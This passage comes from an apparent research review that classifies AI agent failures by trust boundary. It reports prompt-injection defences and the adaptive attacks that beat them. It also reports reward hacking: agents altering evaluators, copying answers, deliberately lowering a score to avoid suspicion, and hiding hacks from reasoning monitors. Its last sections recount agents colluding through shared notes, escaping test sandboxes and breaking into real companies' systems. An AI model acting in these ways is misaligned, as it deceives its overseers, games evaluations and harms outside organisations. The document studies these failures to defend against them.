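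Garby and colleagues' own system closes these gaps. They used a proof-checking program to verify that untrusted data can't influence protected actions unless the plan explicitly "endorses" the data. The guarantee still depends on developers tagging sources correctly and placing checks at every sensitive tool.

### Attack success and lost usefulness

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs, such as banking and office work, that contain text planted to redirect the agent. Researchers measure how often the attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

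Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 AgentDojo banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. The agents completed 32 and 34 of 48 runs with the policy checks off, and 18 each with the checks on. In the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on.

The policy checks roughly halved the agents' usefulness to stop the last 0.8% of attacks. Separating the planner from untrusted text provided most of the protection. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the user's task would never call for, so it wasn't in the plan. But these were standard attacks, and an attacker who knew that only the plan was protected would try to corrupt the values used in it instead. The policy checks would then matter more.

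CaMeL's usefulness varies greatly between studies.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks (Garby and colleagues) | 0% | 37.5% | 67–71% with policy checks off |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-max model (Li and colleagues) | 0% | 43.1% | 66.3% with no defence |
| Attacks that tamper with the user's task (*Beyond Instruction Override*) | 1.3% | 13.3% | 98.0% with a filter that lets through 6.6% of attacks |

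The second row comes from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) and the third from *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). Tallam and Miller cite a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Part of the variation probably comes from the policies, which researchers have to write for each set of tools. The filter in the third test removes injected instructions from incoming text. Most companies would sensibly choose it over an assistant that fails at seven tasks in eight, but a bank might not if the one attack in fifteen that succeeds could empty an account.

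Li and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of detectors with controls at a boundary. In their system, ToolFence, a model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then lists which tools the task permits, which sources their inputs may come from, and how many times they may be called. Ordinary software then checks each call against the list. If a legitimate step is missing, a separate model decides whether to add it. The table gives results for Qwen3-max. AgentLAB is a harder test in which an automated attacker refines its text in advance and spreads it over several records.

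| Defence | Type | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 60.1% | 9.2% | 65.1% |
| MELON | Detector | 61.4% | 8.3% | 63.4% |
| PromptArmor | Detector | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% |
| IPIGuard | Planned tool sequence | 63.5% | 1.8% | 45.4% |
| CaMeL | Separation and tags | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
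| ToolFence | Limits on tools and inputs | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

On AgentDojo, PromptArmor is nearly as good as the boundary controls and far less disruptive than CaMeL. Li and colleagues suspect that models have already seen these standard attacks in training. The detectors do much worse on AgentLAB, where even the best one lets through about twice as many attacks as ToolFence. But ToolFence fails there in nearly three in ten cases, and its results come from the people who built it.

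In the runs that Li and colleagues timed, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, and ToolFence took 1.6 times as long.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a much less favourable result for boundary controls. It tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, which limits the tools and inputs an agent may use, on agents that work through a command shell. Across ten comparisons on five models, neither control clearly reduced attack success, with one possible exception. Progent also cut usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of the four models where the researchers measured it. The researchers had adapted both controls for the shell and warn that the result may not apply to other versions. A plausible explanation is that a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so permission to use it exposes most of what the boundary should protect.

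### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks favours technique-based defences because their developers can train on those attacks or similar ones. Real attackers can change an attack after seeing it fail.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attacks propose text, try it on the defended system, score the result and use the best attempts to produce the next round. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

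Two of the defences try to mark a boundary inside the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to distinguish trusted text from outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95%. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a requirement for completing the user's task, so reminding the model of the task didn't help.

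This is a problem for a scheme that classifies failures by boundary. An engineer who reads "content–agent" could reasonably choose Spotlighting, since it separates trusted from untrusted text. The enforcer entry matters more here than the boundary's name, because both defences still rely on the model to enforce the separation.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller but still large effect. Averaged across the defences it tested on a small Qwen model, the most successful standard attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Some of the defences that did best against standard attacks, including the detectors PIGuard and MELON, failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

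Controls outside the model have done better so far, but the attacks on them have been weaker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a handwritten adaptive attack on Progent, which succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. Since it did worse than the standard attack, it probably wasn't adapted very well. The researchers call the contrast with other defences only suggestive, because they used one attack template and a weaker open model.

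*ROPE* (2026) tested Progent against a stronger attack using AutoDojo, a program that repeatedly rewrites an injected instruction to get past the running defence. Attacks succeeded more often, at over 12% with two of the models, though this was still far below 95%. Progent also left the agents able to do little useful work. *ROPE* presents a competing defence, so its researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in Progent.

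Progent's design helps explain why rewording works. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that Progent uses an extra model to turn the user's request into rules and to update those rules as the agent works. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but an attacker who influences the updates can change what it enforces. DRIFT, another boundary control, uses a model to judge whether each action fits the plan. An analyst should therefore record what writes the rules as well as what enforces them. CaMeL is less exposed to such attacks because its policies are fixed code and its planner never receives the attacker's text.

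### Does failure follow the architecture?

If boundaries matter, agents that use the same model but divide up trust differently should fail at different rates. *Agent-Fence* (February 2026) tested this by running eight agent designs on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with the same 91 research questions. It introduced 14 kinds of attack during long conversations and recorded a break when, for example, the agent used a tool without permission or obeyed someone with no authority.

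The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Designs with wider tool access, more retries or weaker separation between planning, memory and tools generally did worse. In tests on two of the designs, removing persistent memory cut breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%. Looser settings raised the rate of code-execution abuse from 22% to 49%.

So failure varied considerably with the architecture. But the eight designs differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from the overall ranking which boundary caused the difference. The researchers checked some results with a second model and found the same pattern, but gave no figures. Without a matching test of many models on one design, we also can't tell whether the architecture matters more than the model.

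The results for prompt injection itself are unreliable because the text and a table contradict each other. The text gives average break rates below 20% for attacks through prompts, but the table shows direct injection breaking all eight designs at least 30% of the time. The average for authorisation confusion, where an agent obeys the wrong party, is 54%, which is also hard to reconcile with the table, where only one design is above 30%.

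Li and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they removed one part of ToolFence at a time and kept the model and attacks the same. Without the check on where each input came from, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed. The agent still used only permitted tools, but attackers could choose the recipient of a payment or message. This result is good evidence that a control has to check the right property at a boundary crossing, and that limiting the list of tools isn't enough. It doesn't show that a boundary label would have led an engineer to that check.

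### If the model has no boundary, what broke?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C points out that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data separately, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix for this reason. If the model never had such a boundary, it seems wrong to attribute EchoLeak to one breaking.

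Kim and colleagues' definition of a trust boundary still holds despite this objection, because a crossing counts as a boundary whether or not anything guards it effectively. The email crossed a boundary when it passed from the attacker's control into Copilot's working text. Copilot's software could have recorded where the email came from before adding it to that text. After that, only the model could keep the attacker's words separate from the employee's, and it couldn't do so reliably.

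The phrase "the boundary that broke" is still misleading, because it suggests that the boundary used to work and only needs repair. More training and clearer markers may make a model harder to fool, but Nasr and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on these measures alone. When the boundary record lists the model as the enforcer, engineers should put ordinary software around the model and limit what can happen after it is fooled. Chen and colleagues compare an agent to a human delegate whom you only partly trust. Because the delegate might be deceived, you limit what they can do in your name.

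David C recommends almost the same thing, calling the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advising developers to concentrate on fixed safeguards outside it. The article also includes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. This is least privilege applied to whoever wrote the text, and in EchoLeak it would have denied the model access to internal files while it processed the attacker's email.

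The objection and the reply therefore lead to the same repair. This supports thinking about trust and authority when designing defences, but it is weaker support for an eight-part classification, because nearly all prompt injections would get the same label. Truong-Le and colleagues coded 57 attacks in their prompt-injection class, and 56 of them involved the way the model interprets its context or follows instructions. Unlike the shared label for jailbreaks, this one suggests a specific repair that works against many wordings of an attack, but an engineer who already knows the privilege rule probably gains little from it.

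An outside boundary also can't help much when the user wants a document to decide what happens. Attacks on Garby and colleagues' system succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user had authorised the agent to follow the file, the system couldn't detect the fraud from the file's origin. Forbidding the agent to endorse any file could block the attack, but would also prevent it from doing legitimate tasks of this kind.

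Less extreme versions are common. A user may ask an agent to reply to whoever wrote last, or to enter a login code that a website has emailed. *ROPE* reports that on requests that leave such a detail open, its system completed 44.2% of tasks, compared with 24.2% for the best alternative with similarly low attack success. That still leaves more than half of these tasks undone. For payments, it makes more sense to show the user the payee and the amount and ask for confirmation. If the remaining risk is too high, David C says the job may not be a good use for a language model.

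## Reward hacking and the boundary between agent and grader

Unlike a jailbreak or a prompt injection, reward hacking usually has no attacker for engineers to distrust. Whether a boundary label helps depends on how the agent got its undeserved score.

### Two ways to get an undeserved score

*EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking, gives the agent two ways to cheat. The agent gets a programming problem, a file of test cases and a script that runs its solution on them, and it can view, edit and run all of these files. It can edit the script so that every solution passes, or it can leave the script alone and submit a program that contains the expected answers instead of computing them.

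The two hacks need different fixes. Running an untouched copy of the script on another machine would stop the first but not the second, because the second hack's program does give the expected answers to those test cases. *EvilGenie* therefore holds back 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that contains only the visible answers will probably fail the hidden cases.

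The same reasoning works for other reward hacks. If the hack would have failed without access to the scoring code or to answers the agent wasn't meant to see, the agent–grader boundary broke. If it would still have worked, the score was badly specified, and the agent satisfied it by permitted means.

Taken literally, Kim and colleagues' definition also counts a weak test as a boundary failure, because the test is an insufficient check. But this reading would give every reward hack the same label, even though some require isolating the grader and others require rewriting the score. Zheng and colleagues' rule that each category should need one kind of repair supports the narrower reading.

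An earlier paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), draws a similar distinction between reward tampering and "gaming". It defines tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, either by changing the reward function itself or by distorting the information the function receives. In gaming, the agent exploits a reward function without interfering with it. The paper uses "specification gaming" more broadly, for unintended reward obtained by any means, including tampering.

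The boundary between agent and grader can fail without tampering. An agent that copies a stored answer hasn't tampered, because it hasn't influenced the reward process. But the answer has crossed from grader to agent, and isolating the agent from the grader would have prevented that.

| Hack | Reward tampering? | Boundary that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the scoring script | Yes, of the reward function | Agent–grader | Isolate the grader |
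| Making the tests report false results | Yes, of the function's input | Agent–grader | Isolate the grader |
| Copying a stored answer | No | Agent–grader, in the other direction | Remove access to the answer |
| Writing the visible test answers into the program | No | None | Rewrite the score |

Everitt and colleagues reasonably focused on influence because they wanted designs that give an agent no incentive to tamper, however capable it becomes. Someone repairing a test environment will usually care more about access.

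Technique labels can hide the difference. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes a security taxonomy in which "reward hacking" includes both gaming a metric and working around a check. An engineer given only that label wouldn't know whether to isolate the grader or rewrite the score. Cisco also recommends verifying outcomes independently, which would catch a forged result but would catch a gamed score only if the second check measured the right thing.

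### Scoring code and answers within reach

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the independent testing organisation METR describes hacks it found in OpenAI's o3 and other models. One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also switched off the synchronisation that the timing depended on, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported a perfect score.

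In both cases, the boundary failed because the agent's code could read or change the scoring system while it ran. The fix is to calculate the answer, measure the time and record the score somewhere the agent's code can't reach.

METR tested a different remedy, asking the model not to cheat. On one task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of 20 runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that three other wordings gave rates from 70% to 95%. The highest rate came from asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With 20 runs per wording, these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to solving the problem.

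METR suggests that developers who catch a hack during training should patch the scoring function rather than punish the model, though it doesn't measure how well this works. It also found that o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on its HCAST tasks, where the rate was 0.7%, possibly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they used different software around the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much hiding the function would help.

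Checking for suspiciously high scores can miss such hacks, because a model can lower its score to avoid detection. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Moving the labels out of the model's reach would have prevented this hack, however the score looked.

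The best measurements of isolation come from SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public tasks in which agents fix bugs or add features in real software. The original fixes are on the public web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by the coding-tool company Cursor in June 2026, reports an audit in which a model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. It judged that 63% of the successful runs retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs the agent found the fix on the web, and in 9% it searched the project's stored history for it.

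Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Copied fixes made up about 55 percentage points of Opus 4.8's score, but the drop was only 14 points, so it could probably have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without copying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. A frontier model copied the reference solution on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Copying therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to solve a task, but it makes the score an unreliable measure of that ability.

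Whether these lookups breached anything is debatable, because the test environment allowed web access. Jain points out that broad access may be a legitimate part of testing how agents work in a real codebase. Designers must decide what a score should measure before anyone can say what was off limits to the agent. A second coder might instead assign the failure to the runtime–host boundary, because the repair was a network rule. Both labels lead to the same repair here, so the disagreement would affect only the count of failures at each boundary.

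Blocking one route can lead agents to try another. When the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands to get around the block, according to Rogero. In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to influence a test score broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Dan and colleagues found that some agents without network access forged the software packages their solutions depended on. The forged packages didn't appear in the submitted code but affected the score because the grader ran in the agent's own sandbox.

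Dan and colleagues now extract only the agent's code changes, apply them to a fresh copy of the environment and run the tests there. This also defeats a simpler attack they built, which fixed no bug and replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". But a forgery in the submitted code, such as the file that overwrote test results in Houlamy and colleagues' example, still gets into the fresh copy.

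A model may also know answers from its training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks in that older benchmark. The model learned this information before the test began, so no change to the test environment can remove it. The practical remedy is to use tasks the model has never seen.

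### Scores that accept the wrong work

In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI had built a reward model, an AI grader used in training, to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the grader scored answers higher if they mentioned these creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers, which made the problem worse.

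The models submitted answers by the normal route, without reading hidden files or altering code, but the grader rewarded the wrong thing. An engineer who classified this as an agent–grader failure might spend a week securing the grader without getting rid of the goblins. An opinion article in GeekWire recommends limiting what an agent can access instead of trying to control its goals, much as a circuit breaker works regardless of what caused a surge. This is good advice for preventing copied answers and altered scoring code, but it wouldn't fix a grader that rewards goblins.

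Weak software tests are a more ordinary cause of the same problem. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent had to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a version that stored nothing would pass. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and repaired one. More often, in 141 tasks, the tests required something missing from the instructions, which makes correct solutions fail. The whole repair project took 23 engineers 404 hours.

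The repaired benchmark still accepts wrong solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a model to write patches (proposed code changes) that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version, despite the isolated grader and the engineers' review.

That figure measures what the tests would accept, not how often agents exploit them. The success rate also depends on which model attempts the exploit. In Rajan's audit of 49 tasks from the older SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8%. Both models saw the tests and part of the correct fix, which an ordinary agent wouldn't see.

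Rajan had a language model write repair tests, but 61.9% of them rejected the correct solution. Rajan therefore ran the tests and kept only those that the reference solution passed and the wrong one failed. With this rule, the process produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. The tests block those 290 fixes but aren't guaranteed to block new ones.

Another option is to add a grader that reads the work. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes this approach in GSO, a benchmark for speeding up software. The developers added the grader after models exploited the test system, tailored code to the tests and removed features. GPT-5 now compares each passing solution with an expert's and uses written criteria to decide whether the improvement is real. This addresses both kinds of hack, but a model could learn to satisfy the new grader's criteria too.

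| Case | Content label suggests | Technique label suggests | Boundary record suggests | What the evaluators did, and the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 altering the evaluator | Discard impossible scores | Tell or train the model not to cheat | Keep scoring code out of reach | METR excluded hacked runs it found; in its tests, requests left hacking at 70–95% |
| Copied fixes | Discard copied solutions | Search transcripts for lookups | Block the web and stored history | Cursor did so; scores fell by 14 and 21 points |
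| Weak tests | Review solutions for errors | Write stronger tests | Isolate the grader further, if coded as agent–grader | Dan and colleagues repaired or removed tasks; 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accept wrong work |

The boundary record leads to the best repair in the first two cases, though METR doesn't report testing that repair on o3. For weak tests it leads to the worst repair, and the technique label leads to a better one. An engineer can avoid the bad repair by asking whether the hack would survive isolation, but is then relying on that question rather than on the list of boundaries. Jain called the problem reward hacking and still arrived at isolation.

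Some problems need both isolation and better tests. Rajan cites a study in which one model repeatedly attacked a grader and another repaired it, with the grader isolated in its own sandbox. This cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from isolation and how much from better tests.

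### How common each kind is

No published count appears to divide reward hacks in this way. Nearly all of METR's examples involve scoring code or leaked answers, but METR found many of them by inspecting unusually high scores, a method that can miss hacks with ordinary scores. METR also left one ambiguous task out of its count. The instructions allowed only a few operations, but the models often used forbidden ones, and the scorer often failed to detect them. Under the isolation test, this would be a badly specified score.

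Copying was the main problem in Cursor's audit, accounting for 63% of successes, but the auditor looked only for retrieved answers. The rate also varies between models. Dan and colleagues found that, with the network open, only 32 of 642 runs by the newer Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 of those runs downloaded the project the model was supposed to fix.

The nearest figure for badly specified scores comes from training data. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. Another team had used these patches to train a coding agent. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined the reviews. No person checked these labels. Some of the patches it flagged blatantly gamed the tests, such as one that recognised the test's random numbers and returned prepared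 answers. Others may have been honest mistakes, but training would reward those too.

These percentages have different denominators and come from different tasks, so adding or comparing them would not give the share of each kind.

### What models learn from hacking

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A hack during testing invalidates a score, but a hack during training also changes the model, and repairing the grader afterwards doesn't undo that change.

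Anthropic studied this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Models that learned to hack in Anthropic's training environments also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Golechha, Black and Bloom found a weaker effect when they replicated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models on programming problems with three deliberate holes. A model could make every comparison come out as equal, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the reported result. The models learned to hack in most runs where the instructions described the holes, even though the instructions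 also prohibited using them.

Misalignment was much less consistent. In the runs where models learned of the hacks only from training documents and then used them, the overall misalignment rate was between 5.7% and 12.8%. A single evaluation, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the increase. The researchers suggest that larger models or harder-to-memorise hacks might produce a stronger effect. Anthropic's study used the same three holes, all of which break the boundary between agent and grader, so these two studies don't show whether a model learns the same lessons from gaming a bad score by permitted means.

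Other experiments suggest that training on some exploits can make a model more likely to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of them, GPT-OSS models more often used exploits they hadn't trained on. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%, although the tasks were artificial and similar in structure. A model that has learned some exploits could therefore remain more likely to use others even after developers fix the ones they have found.

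A boundary record for reward hacking should therefore state whether the model was in training. If it was, the developers have to decide what to do about the model as well as the grader. They could return to a version from before the hacking began. Anthropic also tested "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that hacking is allowed so that it doesn't learn to hack against instructions. Rogero reports that this worked better than other mitigations, but it has known gaps and researchers don't fully understand why it works.

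Training with a secure grader may still teach a model to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in July 2026. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. If a model aims only for what the leadership wants, believing that the grader rewards dishonesty shouldn't make it more dishonest.

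The researchers then gave the models a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The later version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The earlier version's rates were 40% and 24%. A separate set of 14 coding evaluations also showed a growing preference for the grader.

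This is strong evidence that o3's behaviour came to depend more on beliefs about the grader as training continued. It doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, because the tested versions lacked safety training. A boundary label isn't much use for this problem. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims, so there is no failure to classify. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common, which is closer to what developers would need.

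Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can make hacking harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from a small training run separate from any production model. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the rise in those features reflects the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

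A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. When Google removed what it calls "thought visibility" in a comparable run, the amount of talk about hacking stayed about the same. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease, though the comparison covers only two runs. Golechha and colleagues found that a different training pressure, a common term that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, can also lead models to hide hacks. Some models trained with it hacked while their reasoning described an honest solution.

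Given the technique label "reward hacking", a developer could easily penalise any talk of hacking in the agent's reasoning, which would probably make this problem worse. A boundary record would list the reasoning as something that can pass from agent to grader. That suggests keeping the reasoning out of the grader's input, so that people can still use it to look for hacks.

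## Agents that left their test environments or exceeded their authority

Most reward hacks stay inside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for a way to cheat on a test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies published detailed accounts, so we can compare the repairs that different labels suggest with those the engineers made. But each company decided what to investigate and release.

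### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a flag, a secret code it should only be able to get by breaking in. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service on OpenAI's network, and that service was connected to the internet.

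OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other notes in the package service, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents that are using the service to communicate and to reach other systems. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test. |
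| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service. They take it offline, remove a shared credential and block the known weak points. |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. A day later, agents start getting out through a different flaw in the same service. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and links its agents to the intrusion, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. |

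The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents used accounts on four other services.

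Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's reports give much the same motive. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the package service as a message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it.

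As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents could have cheated without leaving the test environment, and much of the attack was meant to get past a safeguard that didn't exist. Both accounts of the motive can be partly right, since Greenblatt (2026) lists finding solutions to specific tasks among the less common reasons for joining. The researchers also had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the many long transcripts.

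### Cisco's two labels and the boundary record

Cisco classifies the incident as both reward hacking and excessive agency, its term for an agent acting beyond its authority. A record of the same incident by trust boundary lists four crossings.

| Crossing | What the receiver couldn't establish | Check | Repair this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to scorer (agent–grader) | The agent got the flag by solving the task | Missing | Use flags that agents can't generate, and check how they got them |
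| One agent's notes to another (content–agent) | The writer had authority to assign work | Insufficient, with only the model's training to enforce it | Keep agents apart when they use a shared service |
| Test environment to internet (runtime–host) | The traffic only fetched software packages | Faulty | Correct the flaw or remove the service |
| Outside user to Hugging Face | The account's owner sent the request, and the dataset was safe to process | Insufficient for accounts, faulty for datasets | Replace the credentials and close the weak points |

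The last crossing falls outside the scheme's eight boundaries, which describe one organisation's agent and the parts around it. It still belongs in the record because Hugging Face could repair the breach without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the weak points in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It did this before it knew whose agents had attacked it or why, so it couldn't have labelled the attack "reward hacking", and the label wouldn't have helped.

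Cisco recommends one list of controls for this whole group of failures, including least-privilege access to tools, approval for consequential actions, limits on network access and independent checks on outcomes. These controls are sensible and cover most of the repairs in the table. But both of Cisco's labels lead to the same list, so an engineer learns little from choosing between them. The boundary record is more specific about who should repair what.

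Cisco's rules also leave some doubt about its own labels. Cisco has a separate category, goal hijacking, for cases where a user, an attacker, a document or a tool's response gives an agent a new direction. Many agents joined the attack after reading other agents' notes, and OpenAI lists those notes as one of three causes, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. An analyst could therefore reasonably put those agents under goal hijacking, together with victims of prompt injection.

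A content label such as "cyberattack" suggests turning the hacking classifiers back on. OpenAI says the classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but a test of hacking ability can't measure much if the classifiers block the hacking. Hugging Face had a similar problem when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used an open model on their own machines instead.

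The boundary label has an important weakness as a guide to the remedy. "Runtime–host, faulty" accurately describes what OpenAI's responders found on 5 July, and it suggests correcting the fault. They corrected it, but agents found another way out two days after the repairs were finished. OpenAI later removed the package service from the environment. It now puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk agents, on the assumption that any single part can fail.

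An analyst could have reached that stronger repair by recording the check as insufficient, because the separation from the internet depended on one complicated program having no unknown flaws. But the coding procedure wouldn't have required that classification on 5 July. When this boundary contains a capable agent, it is safer to treat every fault in it as a sign that there are more.

The record also has no place for the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But people had already received an alert in June and didn't stop the test, so OpenAI's new rule for responders may matter more than the monitor. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is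 false.

OpenAI also made changes unrelated to the network. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the pause covered some aspects of training. The company is adding training to discourage models from gaining unauthorised access or exploiting weaknesses in graders. It has not yet published evidence that these changes work.

### Claude and the open network

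Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. In six runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environment Anthropic was using.

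| Model | Who was affected | What the model did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but didn't stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen systems ran a malicious software package that Claude had published. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used its credentials to go further. | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
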